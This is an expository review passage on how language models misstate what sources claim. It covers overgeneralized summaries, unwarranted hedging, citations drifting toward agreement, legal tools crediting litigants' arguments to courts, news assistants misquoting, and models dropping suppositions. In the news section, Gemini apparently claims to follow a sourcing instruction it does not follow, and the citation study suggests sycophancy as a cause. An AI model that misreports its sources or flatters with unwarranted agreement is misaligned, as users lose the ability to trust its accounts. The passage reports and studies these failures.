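| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
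|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +69 | +56 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +55 | +60 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +48 | +67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +19 | +4 |

The first three rows contain the paper's headline range of 26% to 73%. Newer models generally did worse than older ones, with some exceptions. The Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original texts, and ChatGPT-4.5 did better than most models from the same period.

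Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more common in every model tested that way except Claude, and multiplied the odds of one by 1.90 across models. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether "do not introduce any inaccuracies" backfires the way telling someone not to think of a pink elephant does, though they haven't tested this. A simpler possibility is that the instruction doesn't specify that accuracy includes preserving tense and scope. Belem and colleagues had more success when they named what to preserve.

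The two studies also found conflicting effects of randomness, so lowering the temperature isn't a dependable remedy. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend low temperatures because the odds of a generalized conclusion in their data were 76% lower at temperature 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found the opposite effect on certainty. Less random output may keep the original's tense but lose its hedges, though nobody has measured both on the same summaries.

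Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarize clinical studies for other doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human summaries of the same articles. The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is too strong, because odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 40% of the human summaries were generalized, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at 76%, less than twice as many. The human summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles, so specialists can evidently avoid the problem, though writers in a university press office might not do as well.

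### Is "is" an error where the source had "was"?

The coding was consistent, with agreement between coders of 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It is less clear whether the coding identifies real errors, because the headline measure largely measures changes in tense. In the paper's breakdown by type for the older models, the number of overgeneralized summaries exactly equals the number that changed from past to present tense, in all eight combinations of model and prompt. The definitions make this likely, since generics are always in the present tense and recommendations nearly always are.

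In one of the paper's examples, an abstract reported that among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated with" fewer cancers than no surgery. DeepSeek wrote that the study "concluded that bariatric surgery is associated with" fewer cancers than nonsurgical care in adults with obesity. The summary kept the population, the comparison and the attribution to the study, but it counts as an overgeneralization because it changed "was" to "is". The coding also counts generics hedged with words such as "may".

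Other cases are much worse. A trial in young people with type 2 diabetes found that the drug dulaglutide, at two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, whether or not the patients were taking certain other treatments. It had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, leaving out the doses, the time limit and the body mass index result. This summary is coded in the same category as the surgery example, so the rates don't show how many summaries left out something a doctor would need.

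Still, the change of tense from "was associated" to "is associated" matters because it turns a finding about a sample into a general claim, and readers do seem to respond to the difference. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) found that laypeople judged scientific generics to be more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. A scientist may therefore write a generic with unstated exceptions in mind, and a model may summarize it as if it had none.

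Checking a summary only against the abstract also misses anything the authors lost when they wrote the abstract. Thelwall (2026, *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*) had an open OpenAI model rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, the claim was weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract or conclusion. No human ratings confirm this, but if it is right, a faithful summary of an abstract can still overstate what the authors say in the full article.

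### When a model adds doubt instead

Some newer models make the opposite mistake. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from pre-ChatGPT computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. Another model recorded whether each original claim was kept, softened or retracted. A claim counted as retracted if the revision said that it didn't hold as originally stated or hadn't been shown.

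GPT-4o softened 15% of claims, GPT-5.5 softened 28%, and GPT-6 Astra softened 38%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12%. GPT-6 Astra also retracted another 7.9%, which the other models almost never did. GPT-5.5 and later GPT models also included clearly more qualifications with no basis in the paragraph than the authors' originals did.

How often the models added unsupported qualifications depended heavily on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model added any. They appeared when the prompt mentioned reviewers, and were most common when it asked the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns. A request for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of review, had nearly as much effect as the original request. Asking for accuracy narrowed these models' claims, but it had broadened the claims of most of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested in 2025.

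These results don't contradict those of Belem and colleagues, whose models had to preserve a text rather than defend it. Polishing, the request closest to paraphrasing, produced little defensive writing. But GPT-5.4 also tended to lower certainty when rewriting news, which suggests that added doubt isn't confined to peer review. A user who asks a recent GPT model for a "careful" summary may get weaker claims than the author made.

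Many of GPT-6 Astra's retreats from the papers' claims were scientifically justified. Two doctoral students checked 58 claims from its rewrites against the full papers. Most of these claims were chosen because the model seemed to have retracted them. The rewrites had changed 48 of the claims, and both students considered 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. But both judged 36 of 60 added qualifications redundant.

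A warranted change can still misreport what the authors claimed. In one case, the authors wrote that their network "has better stability properties", and a GPT model's revision read "we therefore do not claim" that it does. Authors can accept or reject such a revision, but the same sentence would be false in a summary because they did make the claim. This is the reverse of an endorsement error, since it presents the authors as withholding a claim they made.

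Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, compared machine learning papers from before and after the release of ChatGPT and found that hedging had fallen by 23%. They suspect that writing with models caused the drop, but other changes in the field over those years could also have contributed.

### Lost suppositions, conditions and attributions

Belem et al. and Liao et al. measured hedging and commitment to claims, and Peters and Chin-Yee measured scope, but none of them measured whether a model distinguished a supposition from what the author asserts. Suppose a model summarizes the minimum wage passage as "The author argues that a rise may cut poverty." A certainty judge would record only that this is more tentative than Smith's claim. It would miss the serious mistake, which is attributing to the author a view that is Smith's and that depends on an assumption the author rejects.

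Lists of summary errors come closer. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TofuEval*, had linguists check summaries of interviews and council meetings, and sorted the mistakes into seven types. Two of them concern status:

- "Stating opinion as fact" covers a summary that said "airlines have forfeited the right to self-regulate", which was one speaker's opinion. The same sentence said that government intervention "may be needed", so it contained a hedge and still lost the attribution.
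- "Tense/modality error" covers a summary that said a judge "has allowed" students who had failed to potentially graduate. The source said only that the ruling could allow it. This is a possibility presented as a fact, which is the nearest item on the list to a lost supposition.

When summarizing the main topics of a conversation, GPT-3.5 Turbo made an error in 8.8% of its sentences about interviews and 4.4% of those about meetings. The averages for all five models were 17.5% and 14.4%. These rates cover all seven types of error, so they are upper limits for the two that involve status. The models are also now old. Tang and colleagues left out errors that span more than one sentence. A supposition usually has its marker in one sentence and its consequences in others, so their method could miss cases where a summary drops the marker.

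Later error lists have similar gaps. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten types of error for financial texts, including omitted qualifiers and overgeneralization, but none covers suppositions. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) adds a category for jokes, sarcasm and metaphors that a summary reports literally. Such a summary presents the speaker's words as an assertion when the speaker didn't assert them, as does a summary that drops the word "suppose".

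Any count of such errors will be somewhat uncertain, because readers can reasonably disagree about what a summary says. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) re-examined 770 of the sentences about council meetings and found that 131 (17%) were faithful on one plausible reading and unfaithful on another. In one of their other examples, a news summary drops a qualification. The article said that medical cannabis helps with chronic pain and some other conditions, but that there is little or no convincing evidence for its use against depression, headaches or epilepsy. The summary said only that there was "limited or no convincing evidence that it works". A reader could take this to be about those last three conditions or about medical cannabis as a whole.

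Attributions have had more attention than conditions. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives the example of a drug recall in which a company said an impurity had come from an outside supplier, while government investigators traced it to the company's own plant. A model's summary refers to "an impurity linked to a third-party solvent supplier". The summary doesn't attribute this explanation to the company and omits the investigators' finding, so readers can't tell that the explanation is disputed.

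It is harder to say how often this happens. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* found errors in 12 of 40 answers about documents on the TikTok ban. One answer stated a senator's opinion about the app's dangers as fact. But the study doesn't count such cases separately, and only one person coded the answers. In a much larger study by the European Broadcasting Union (2025), journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to news questions. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a broadcasting association's account of the research, reports that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems. That figure combines missing attributions with misleading and incorrect ones, so it doesn't show how often the assistants left out the speaker.

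*ARC* (2025) examined how well summaries of long documents covered the main arguments, and found that models left out important information more often than they misrepresented it. But an omission can also misrepresent a claim's status. A summary that repeats Smith's argument but omits "Smith holds that" is wrong, not just incomplete, because it no longer shows that the argument is Smith's.

Karkehabadi and colleagues' method could help count dropped conditions. It alters a chosen fact in the source and tests whether the summary depends on that fact. They tried it on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, with one summary in each pair including the fact and the other omitting it. Given a random summary of each kind, the method would correctly identify which one included the fact 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 64% for the best method that used only the texts. Because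 half the summaries omitted the fact by design, the test doesn't show how often models drop conditions in practice.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often summaries drop the signal that a claim is only supposed. This may be partly because studies have used clinical abstracts, X-ray reports and council meetings, which contain plenty of hedges but few extended arguments from a premise the author rejects. Philosophy papers, legal opinions and mathematical proofs would provide many more of these arguments.

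## Quoting and citing with the right attribution

A review of the minimum wage debate might contain this sentence about the running example:

> The author states that "a minimum wage rise costs no jobs".

The quoted words match the passage exactly, but in the passage they follow "Suppose", and the author rejects the claim three sentences later. The quotation therefore attributes to the author the opposite of their view. A suspicious reader who searches the original for the quoted words will find them and may well stop checking.

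### Wording, support and endorsement

Anyone who checks a quotation or citation can check three separate things:

- wording: whether the quoted words occur in the source
- support: whether the cited passage supports the sentence that cites it
- endorsement: whether the source's author holds the claim

The quotation above passes the wording check but fails the endorsement check. It passes the support check only if the checker looks at the clause alone, because the whole passage ends by rejecting the claim.

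The support check gets weaker in a longer text. In the essay version of the example, "Benefit payments fall" comes several paragraphs after the "suppose" that governs it. If a model cites that paragraph for the claim that benefit payments fall, the wording matches and the paragraph supports the claim, although the author never asserts it. An opponent's view can pass the check in the same way. An author who spends a page setting out Smith's case may write "Smith holds that" once and omit it from the sentences that follow. Any of those sentences would support a citation to the author, who may reject them all on the next page.

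Most automatic tests of citations cover wording or support. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on models that back up their text with evidence, and found 300 different metrics. The common ones work in three ways:

| Type of metric | What it compares | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The words in the model's text and in the evidence | Wording, loosely |
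| Entailment | The model's sentence and the source, using a second model to judge whether the source implies the sentence | Support |
| Match to a reference list | The documents the model cited and those it should have cited | Whether it is the right document |

Schreieder and colleagues sort the metrics into seven dimensions, none of which is the author's stance. "Preservation" measures how much a model's draft changes when the model revises it to fit the evidence, not whether the draft keeps the author's stance.

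Entailment models come closest to checking endorsement. "Smith holds that the rise would cut poverty" does not imply that the rise would cut poverty, so a good entailment model should reject a claim that cites this sentence but leaves out Smith. A word-overlap metric would probably accept it. But even a perfect entailment model can only use the text it receives. In the survey, 43% of the studies cited whole documents, 40% paragraphs and 12% single sentences, and sentence-level citation was growing faster than the other two. Citing a single sentence helps readers find the words quickly, but it also makes it more likely that "suppose" or "Smith holds that" lies outside the cited text.

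### Do models cite to agree or to disagree?

A person who cites a work also takes a stance on it, whether agreeing with it, disputing it or only mentioning it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared the stances of six models with those of human authors. They removed about 64,000 sentences containing citations, one at a time, from 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing. For each gap, the model received the sentences on either side, the section heading, some details of the paper and the number of works to cite. It had to choose the works, write a replacement sentence and label its own citation as supporting, contrasting or mentioning. The papers came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the missing sentences.

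An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled the human and model sentences separately, without seeing the titles of the cited works. It used these definitions:

- Supporting: the cited work provides evidence, methods or findings in line with the citing paper.
- Contrasting: the cited work is a rival approach, a contradictory finding, or a baseline that the citing paper improves on or disagrees with.
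- Mentioning: the cited work is background, with no clear support or contrast.

The table shows the results for people and for three of the models. All but the last row use the judge's labels.

| | People | GPT-5.1 | Qwen2.5 72B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 21% | 41% | 39% | 38% |
| Contrasting citations | 19% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Contrasting originals that stayed contrasting | – | 45% | 45% | 35% |
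| Contrasting originals that became supporting | – | 29% | 28% | 31% |
| Citations the model itself called supporting | – | 67% | 59% | 75% |

The six models turned criticism into endorsement far more often than the reverse. Depending on the model, 12.5% to 31.1% of contrasting citation sentences became supporting, while 3.6% to 7.6% of supporting ones became contrasting. All six models also wrote fewer contrasting citations than people did, and all but Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote more supporting ones.

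Much of that asymmetry follows from a general lean towards agreement. If GPT-5.1 had ignored the surrounding sentences and written supporting citations 41% of the time and contrasting ones 14% of the time, it would have turned 41% of the criticisms into support and 14% of the supporting citations into criticism. It made both errors less often than that, so it was making some use of the context. The paper's discussion also overstates the results when it reports that models most often replaced lost criticism with support. For the three models in the table, lost criticisms were about as likely to become neutral as supporting. For the model with the 12.5% rate, at least 37% of criticisms must have become neutral, since no model kept more than 50.6% of them.

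The models were never shown the sentences they were replacing, so none of them misreported a criticism it had been shown. In one example, the human authors wrote that studies had "pointed out" that language models fail at a practical form of theory of mind (working out what others think). GPT-5.1 filled the gap by writing that recent work had shown abilities like theory of mind in language models, citing a 2023 paper called *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. That is a fair account of the paper, so the citation passes the endorsement check, but GPT-5.1 did not make the objection that the human authors had made at that point.

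The judge may also have mislabeled the human sentence in this example. It labeled the sentence contrasting, but "pointed out" endorses the cited study, so the citation looks supporting under the definitions above. The authors are criticizing language models, not that study. If the judge often made this mistake, some of the criticism that models lost was really agreement with a critical paper.

Liu and colleagues also compared sections of the papers, dividing each writer's rate of contrasting citations in a section by that writer's average across sections. In discussion sections, people wrote contrasting citations at 1.16 times their average rate, and the models at only 0.49 to 0.89 times theirs. The gap in actual rates is wider, because the models' averages were lower. In background sections, the figure was 0.70 for people and 0.45 to 0.60 for the models. In limitations sections, by contrast,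 the models were far above their own averages. The discussion sections matter most here because that is where authors argue with other people's work at length.

### How far to trust the labels

The main results don't depend on the models' own statements of intent, which don't match what the models wrote. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 75% of its citations as supporting, about twice the judge's figure. Most of the models labeled fewer than 9% of their citations as contrasting. A tool that asked a model for its stance and showed readers the answer would make the literature look more in agreement than even the model's own sentences do.

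The results depend on the LLM judge. Liu and colleagues write in their limitations section that they did not validate the labels against human judgement, but their appendix describes a small check of that kind. Three people labelled 90 of the human sentences, and the judge's labels matched the majority label on 73% of them. The same three people also labelled GPT-5.1's replacements, which were available for 77 of the 90 sentences.

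| | Contrasting, original → GPT-5.1 | Supporting, original → GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 26% → 18% | 37% → 55% |
| Gemini judge | 35% → 19% | 34% → 56% |
| DeepSeek judge | 27% → 9% | 22% → 39% |

People and judges agree that support rose by roughly 20 points, but they agree less about how far criticism fell. Both judges recorded about twice the fall that the people did, and eight points in 77 sentences is only about six sentences. Each of the three people also recorded a fall, so it probably isn't just an artefact of the judges. The lean towards agreement is well supported for GPT-5.1, but the size of the drop in criticism is less certain.

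In a sample where a third of the human citations were contrasting, GPT-5.1's share stayed at about 10% even when it could read the full paragraph and the paper's abstract, or search the web. A simple lack of information is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Liu and colleagues suggest sycophancy, the tendency of models to be agreeable, but they didn't test this.

### What the court held and what a litigant argued

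Judges' opinions contain many claims the court doesn't endorse. An opinion usually sets out what each side argued and what a lower court decided before it gives the court's own ruling, or holding. Lawyers cite a case mainly for its holding, because that is the part that can bind later courts. A citation that presents the losing side's argument as the holding is worse for a lawyer than no citation.

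Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. These were Lexis+ AI and two products from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without any documents. They registered their 202 questions publicly in advance, so they couldn't select questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong:

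- 80 were general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation.
- 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or recent changes in the law.
- 22 contained a false premise.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

The researchers scored every answer by hand. They called an answer "misgrounded" if it cited a source that did not support its claim. Their example is the true statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or misgrounded. By that definition, Westlaw's tool hallucinated on about a third of the questions and the other two on more than one in six. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and its links led to real documents, but a real document may not support the claim.

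Two of the paper's ten examples from Westlaw confuse a litigant with the court. *Bragg v. Linden Research* was a dispute over virtual property in the online game Second Life. According to the opinion, Linden, the defendant, had announced that it would recognize players' full intellectual property protection. Westlaw's tool kept nearly all of the opinion's wording but answered that the court had recognized it. In the other example, the tool answered that the court in *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* had recognized a federal sentencing statute as unconstitutional, when the defendant had argued this and the court had rejected the argument.

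Some of the other errors attribute a lower court's view, rather than a litigant's, to the court that wrote the opinion. Westlaw's tool credited the Supreme Court of Alaska with the view that public policy ruled out damages for emotional distress after a misdiagnosis. That was the trial court's view, which the Supreme Court had described in order to reverse it. For each of these errors, a word search would find a relevant passage in a real opinion, and a short enough excerpt might seem to support the answer.

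These are the clearest published examples of a tool presenting a rejected claim as its source's own position. But Magesh and colleagues don't count them separately, so readers can't tell from the paper how common they were. The retrieval step may have contributed to these errors if it gave the language model the paragraph that described the argument but not the one that rejected it.

The results are also dated. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024, and Westlaw's tool appears to have relied on GPT-4. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), three newer legal tools and ChatGPT matched or beat lawyers on the accuracy of legal research. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, according to a summary of the LawSites report, so the test doesn't show whether their tools had improved. An accuracy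 score also can't show how often a tool attributes a litigant's argument to a court.

beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product. The case shows that a lawyer can still file a brief without catching such errors, but one brief doesn't show how often they happen.

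### Quotations in answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), the full report of the broadcasters' study of how AI assistants answer news questions, also gives figures for direct quotations. Journalists checked whether the words matched the cited source and whether the assistant named the right speaker. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with a quotation. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least.

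That figure includes both misworded quotes and quotes attributed to the wrong speaker. ChatGPT misquoted Justin Trudeau as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war", when he had called them "a very stupid thing to do". Searching the source for the quoted words would catch that error, but not the one in ChatGPT's answer about the minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States. That answer quoted the words "balanced and fair" correctly but attributed them to President Zelensky. Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister, had said them, and the article ChatGPT cited named her.

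Nieman Lab reports that in an earlier BBC study, 13% of the quotations that assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the cited article. This figure is similar to the later study's, but the two don't show whether assistants have become better at quoting, because the BBC counted quotations and the later study counted answers, each of which might contain several quotations.

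### Opinions reported as fact, or as the broadcaster's own

The journalists also rated whether each answer separated opinion from fact and attributed opinions correctly. They found significant problems in 6% of all answers. The companion guide, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), divides these problems into two kinds.

Language models sometimes present a source's opinion as fact, without attribution. Copilot did this with the White House's claim that US tariffs matched those of America's trading partners and took account of their subsidies and regulations. Several economists had disputed that claim. Copilot did the same with a Czech politician's praise of NATO, taken from a radio interview.

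Other answers attribute opinions to the wrong source, and some of these are endorsement errors in the strict sense. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT", argued that Viktor Orbán's reforms had undermined democratic institutions in Hungary. SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, had taken no such position. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis showing that climate change had raised the risk of fires around Los Angeles, but the claim came from a researcher at Imperial College London. Journalists mostly report other people's claims, so an assistant that treats the broadcaster as the speaker will misattribute many of them.

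The set-up may have encouraged this mistake. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources in 54% of its answers, typically by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4%. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini was claiming to follow the instruction without actually following it. People who ask about the news without naming a broadcaster might see fewer of these false attributions. The journalists may also have been strict because they were judging how assistants had treated their own employers.

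In one answer, Perplexity wrongly treated a source's silence as a denial. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it found nothing about this on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, "according to" the broadcaster, he had not.

The assistants gave these answers in May and June 2025, in their free versions. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the figures a year later in its report on the broadcasters' campaign for stricter rules, but they probably overstate the problem in current models. In the BBC's own answers, the share with significant problems in separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3% between two rounds of research about six months apart. The comparison is rough, because the first round had 362 answers and the second 237, and the method changed slightly. But the first round used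 paid versions of at least three of the four assistants, so the switch to free ones is unlikely to explain the improvement.

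## Continuing an argument from its assumptions

People ask a model to continue an argument when they want to see where an assumption leads or how an opponent might develop a case. Because the model writes new sentences, a reader can't check the continuation by searching the source for its words, as they could with a quotation.

Imagine that a user gives a model the opening of the minimum wage passage, "Suppose a minimum wage rise costs no jobs. Smith holds that the rise would then cut poverty", and asks it to go on. A sound continuation might be "If Smith is right, the state would also spend less on benefits." The model could instead make any of these mistakes:

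| Failure | What the model writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the supposition | "But with fewer people in work, benefit payments would go up." | It relies on job losses, which the supposition rules out |
| Failing to discharge it | "So a minimum wage rise cuts benefit payments." | The conclusion has lost its "if" |
| Adopting it | "The author is right that a minimum wage rise costs no jobs." | It treats the supposition as the author's view and the model's own |

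A model that states a conclusion without saying that it depends on a supposition may just be wording it carelessly. If the user then asks whether minimum wage rises cost jobs, the model may give the same answer as it would have before the exercise. A model that had adopted the supposition would answer differently.

### Returning to what the model already knows

Reasoning from a false supposition means setting one belief aside while keeping the others. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, illustrate this with the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The syllogisms that researchers use to measure content effects don't require this, because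 they supply every premise. But a model continuing an argument about wages has to work out which beliefs to keep, because nobody who writes "suppose a wage rise causes no job losses" lists everything else that stays the same.

Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about causes. Each question began with an instruction to assume a causal claim of one of four kinds. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 without extra training.

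| The assumed claim | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the model knows | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause infrastructure damage? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50% |
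| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

The first and last rows are controls, which show that the models could recall and link ordinary causal facts and that an irrelevant assumption seldom misled them. So the low scores in the middle rows come from having to combine an assumed claim with stored knowledge. Contradiction explains only part of the loss, because accuracy fell to between 60% and 75% even when the claim was merely new. Yamin and colleagues regard those claims as a milder conflict, since a model's stored knowledge probably implies that rain doesn't make children eat vegetables.

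Telling GPT-4o to think step by step didn't prevent the fall to about 50%, although reasoning before answering removed most of the errors on syllogisms with implausible conclusions. Further training on 160 worked examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy to about 90% on new claims but barely helped with contradictory ones.

A score of 50% is hard to interpret on yes-or-no questions. If the assumption always reversed the right answer, a model that ignored every assumption would score 0%. A model that ignored half of them would score 50%, and so would one that guessed. Yamin and colleagues report that the answers switched between stored facts and assumed ones, which fits a model that ignores some assumptions and follows others.

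Some of the "wrong" answers are also defensible. Even if excessive rain made deserts expand, too much water could still kill cacti. The assumption doesn't settle which other facts about rain still hold, and the version of the prompt without step-by-step reasoning told models to "feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context". A model that answered "no" might have accepted the assumption and drawn a different conclusion from it than the researchers did.

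To find out why models struggle, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an invented world of entities and relations. These models learned to combine two facts they had memorized separately. The researchers then trained them further on questions that began with a false premise. Some premises changed the answer, as in the Eiffel Tower question, while others did not affect it, such as moving New York to Canada in a question about the Eiffel Tower.

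The small models made the opposite mistake from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They quickly learned to repeat whatever entity the premise named, which is like answering "Canada" to the New York question. They never did well on irrelevant premises, even though these made up a third of the extra training. A separate task that changed only the answer format didn't cause this problem, so the extra training had not simply erased what the models knew.

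The problem disappeared when the training data included questions with false premises from the beginning, and accuracy on even the hardest kind of question approached 100%. It reached that level faster when a special marker preceded each of these questions, which is encouraging because "suppose" is this kind of marker. Yamin and colleagues suspect that commercial models tend to rely on stored facts because companies train them to be factual. The experiment can't confirm this because the small models had no such training.

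### Losing the premise in a long answer

A model answering a yes-or-no question has little opportunity to stop following the supposition. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested answers several paragraphs long, which are closer to what users get when they ask a model to continue an argument. They collected 611 what-if questions from sites such as Quora, AlternateHistory and Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, and kept 220 after review and rewriting. About half concern science and engineering, and most of the rest concern history and society.

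Such questions have no single right answer. Given the premise that smartphones never caught on, one writer might predict slower growth of the mobile internet and another might describe some other portable device, and both would be consistent with the premise. A writer who describes passengers hailing taxis on their phones has probably dropped the premise.

GPT-5.4 marked the answers in two ways:

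- For the process score, it broke each answer into claims, identified the causal links between them, and judged whether the answer stated each link clearly. The score is the share of links that pass.
- For the rubric score, it rated the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question. These include staying faithful to the premise and covering the important mechanisms.

The final score is the average of the two. Wang and colleagues then labelled what had gone wrong in the answers that scored below 60. "Premise drift" means the answer departs from the premise, and "causal gap" means a step in the causal story is missing or unsupported.

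| Model | Final score | Weak answers with premise drift | Weak answers with a causal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 14.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 38.8% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.1 | 35.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 38.8% | 59.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 38.6% | 66.5% |

Causal gaps were at least one and a half times as common as premise drift in every model. Most weak answers therefore failed because the causal story didn't hold together. Premise drift was still common, even though these models were much newer than GPT-4o.

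The percentages apply only to weak answers. If half of Claude's answers scored below 60, weak answers with drift would make up about 15% of the total, and the better answers, which nobody labelled, might also contain drift. An answer can also have both labels, because a model that goes back to reasoning about the real world halfway through will often leave a gap there. The labels therefore separate the two kinds of failure less cleanly than Yamin and colleagues' controls do.

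The final score is a poor measure of whether a model kept the supposition. In an answer about a world without smartphones, the sentence "People hail taxis by phone, so taxi ranks close" would still pass the process test because it states a clear causal link. Only the rubric half of the score penalizes this drift, and faithfulness to the premise is one of several criteria in the rubric. The final scores agree fairly well with human ratings (a correlation of 0.83, against 0.94 between human raters), but that comparison doesn't validate the drift labels.

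A dropped supposition is fairly easy to notice. A reader who remembers the assumption that the rise costs no jobs will be puzzled when unemployed workers appear two paragraphs later. A missing "if" is harder to notice, since the reasoning before it may be good.

### Following suppositions through a model's reasoning

A continuation might read, "Suppose a minimum wage rise costs no jobs. Then low earners take home more. Then they spend more in local shops. So a minimum wage rise is good for local shops." The last sentence should begin "So if a rise costs no jobs". Human writers often leave out such phrases and trust the reader to supply them, so the omission alone doesn't prove a mistake. It becomes a mistake when the writer stops supposing that a rise costs no jobs but still relies on the conclusion.

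To see whether models do this, we can look at reasoning traces, the working that reasoning models write before they answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) developed a way to map these traces. They split a trace into short steps, label what each step does, and draw labelled arrows from earlier steps to later ones that depend on or respond to them.

One of the labels is "assumption", for a premise that the model marks as not necessarily true. In the annotation guide, an assumption has a scope, the later steps that hold only if the assumption does. This is the same idea as the box Jaśkowski drew around a supposition. The guide tells annotators not to label a step as a conclusion while it is within the scope of an assumption.

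Lee and colleagues collected 1,260 traces, with about 248,000 steps, from five models. Three were reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-oss-120B) and two were not. The models worked on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and debating topics such as whether to prohibit flag burning. Language models did most of the labelling. The researchers then counted two patterns:

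- An arrow labelled "attack" from an assumption to a later reasoning step means that the later step contradicts the assumption. They call this proof by contradiction, and found 161 cases, or about one for every eight traces.
- An arrow labelled "proceed" from one assumption to another means that the model is working through alternatives, such as "if it were 4" and then "if it were 6". They found 2,514 of these, or about two per trace.

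Together the patterns cover 41.9% of the assumption steps. If each pattern covers one or two such steps, assumptions make up very roughly 3% to 5% of all steps in the traces.

So the models made suppositions and often used them in recognizable ways, mostly to search through possibilities and only rarely to refute something. The figure of 161 may even overstate how often they gave real proofs by contradiction. The minimum wage passage would count as one, because its author supposes that a rise eliminates no jobs and then rejects this. But the author rejects it on outside evidence about hours worked, without deriving a contradiction from it. A model that guesses a value and later corrects it could produce the same pattern of supposing something and then rejecting it.

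The counts are also approximate because they depend on the arrows, which are harder to label than the steps. The automatic arrows had an F1 of 0.646 on the traces that people had annotated by hand. They had an F1 of 0.869 on 30 other traces, but there the researchers corrected the automatic labels instead of labelling from scratch, which tends to raise the score.

None of the labels marks the step that discharges an assumption. An arrow from "if it were 4" to "if it were 6" shows that the model moved on to another case, but not that it finished with 4 or kept its conclusions about 4 out of the next case. The other 58.1% of assumptions fit neither pattern. Some may lead to a properly stated "if A, then B", and the model may start treating others as facts later in the trace.

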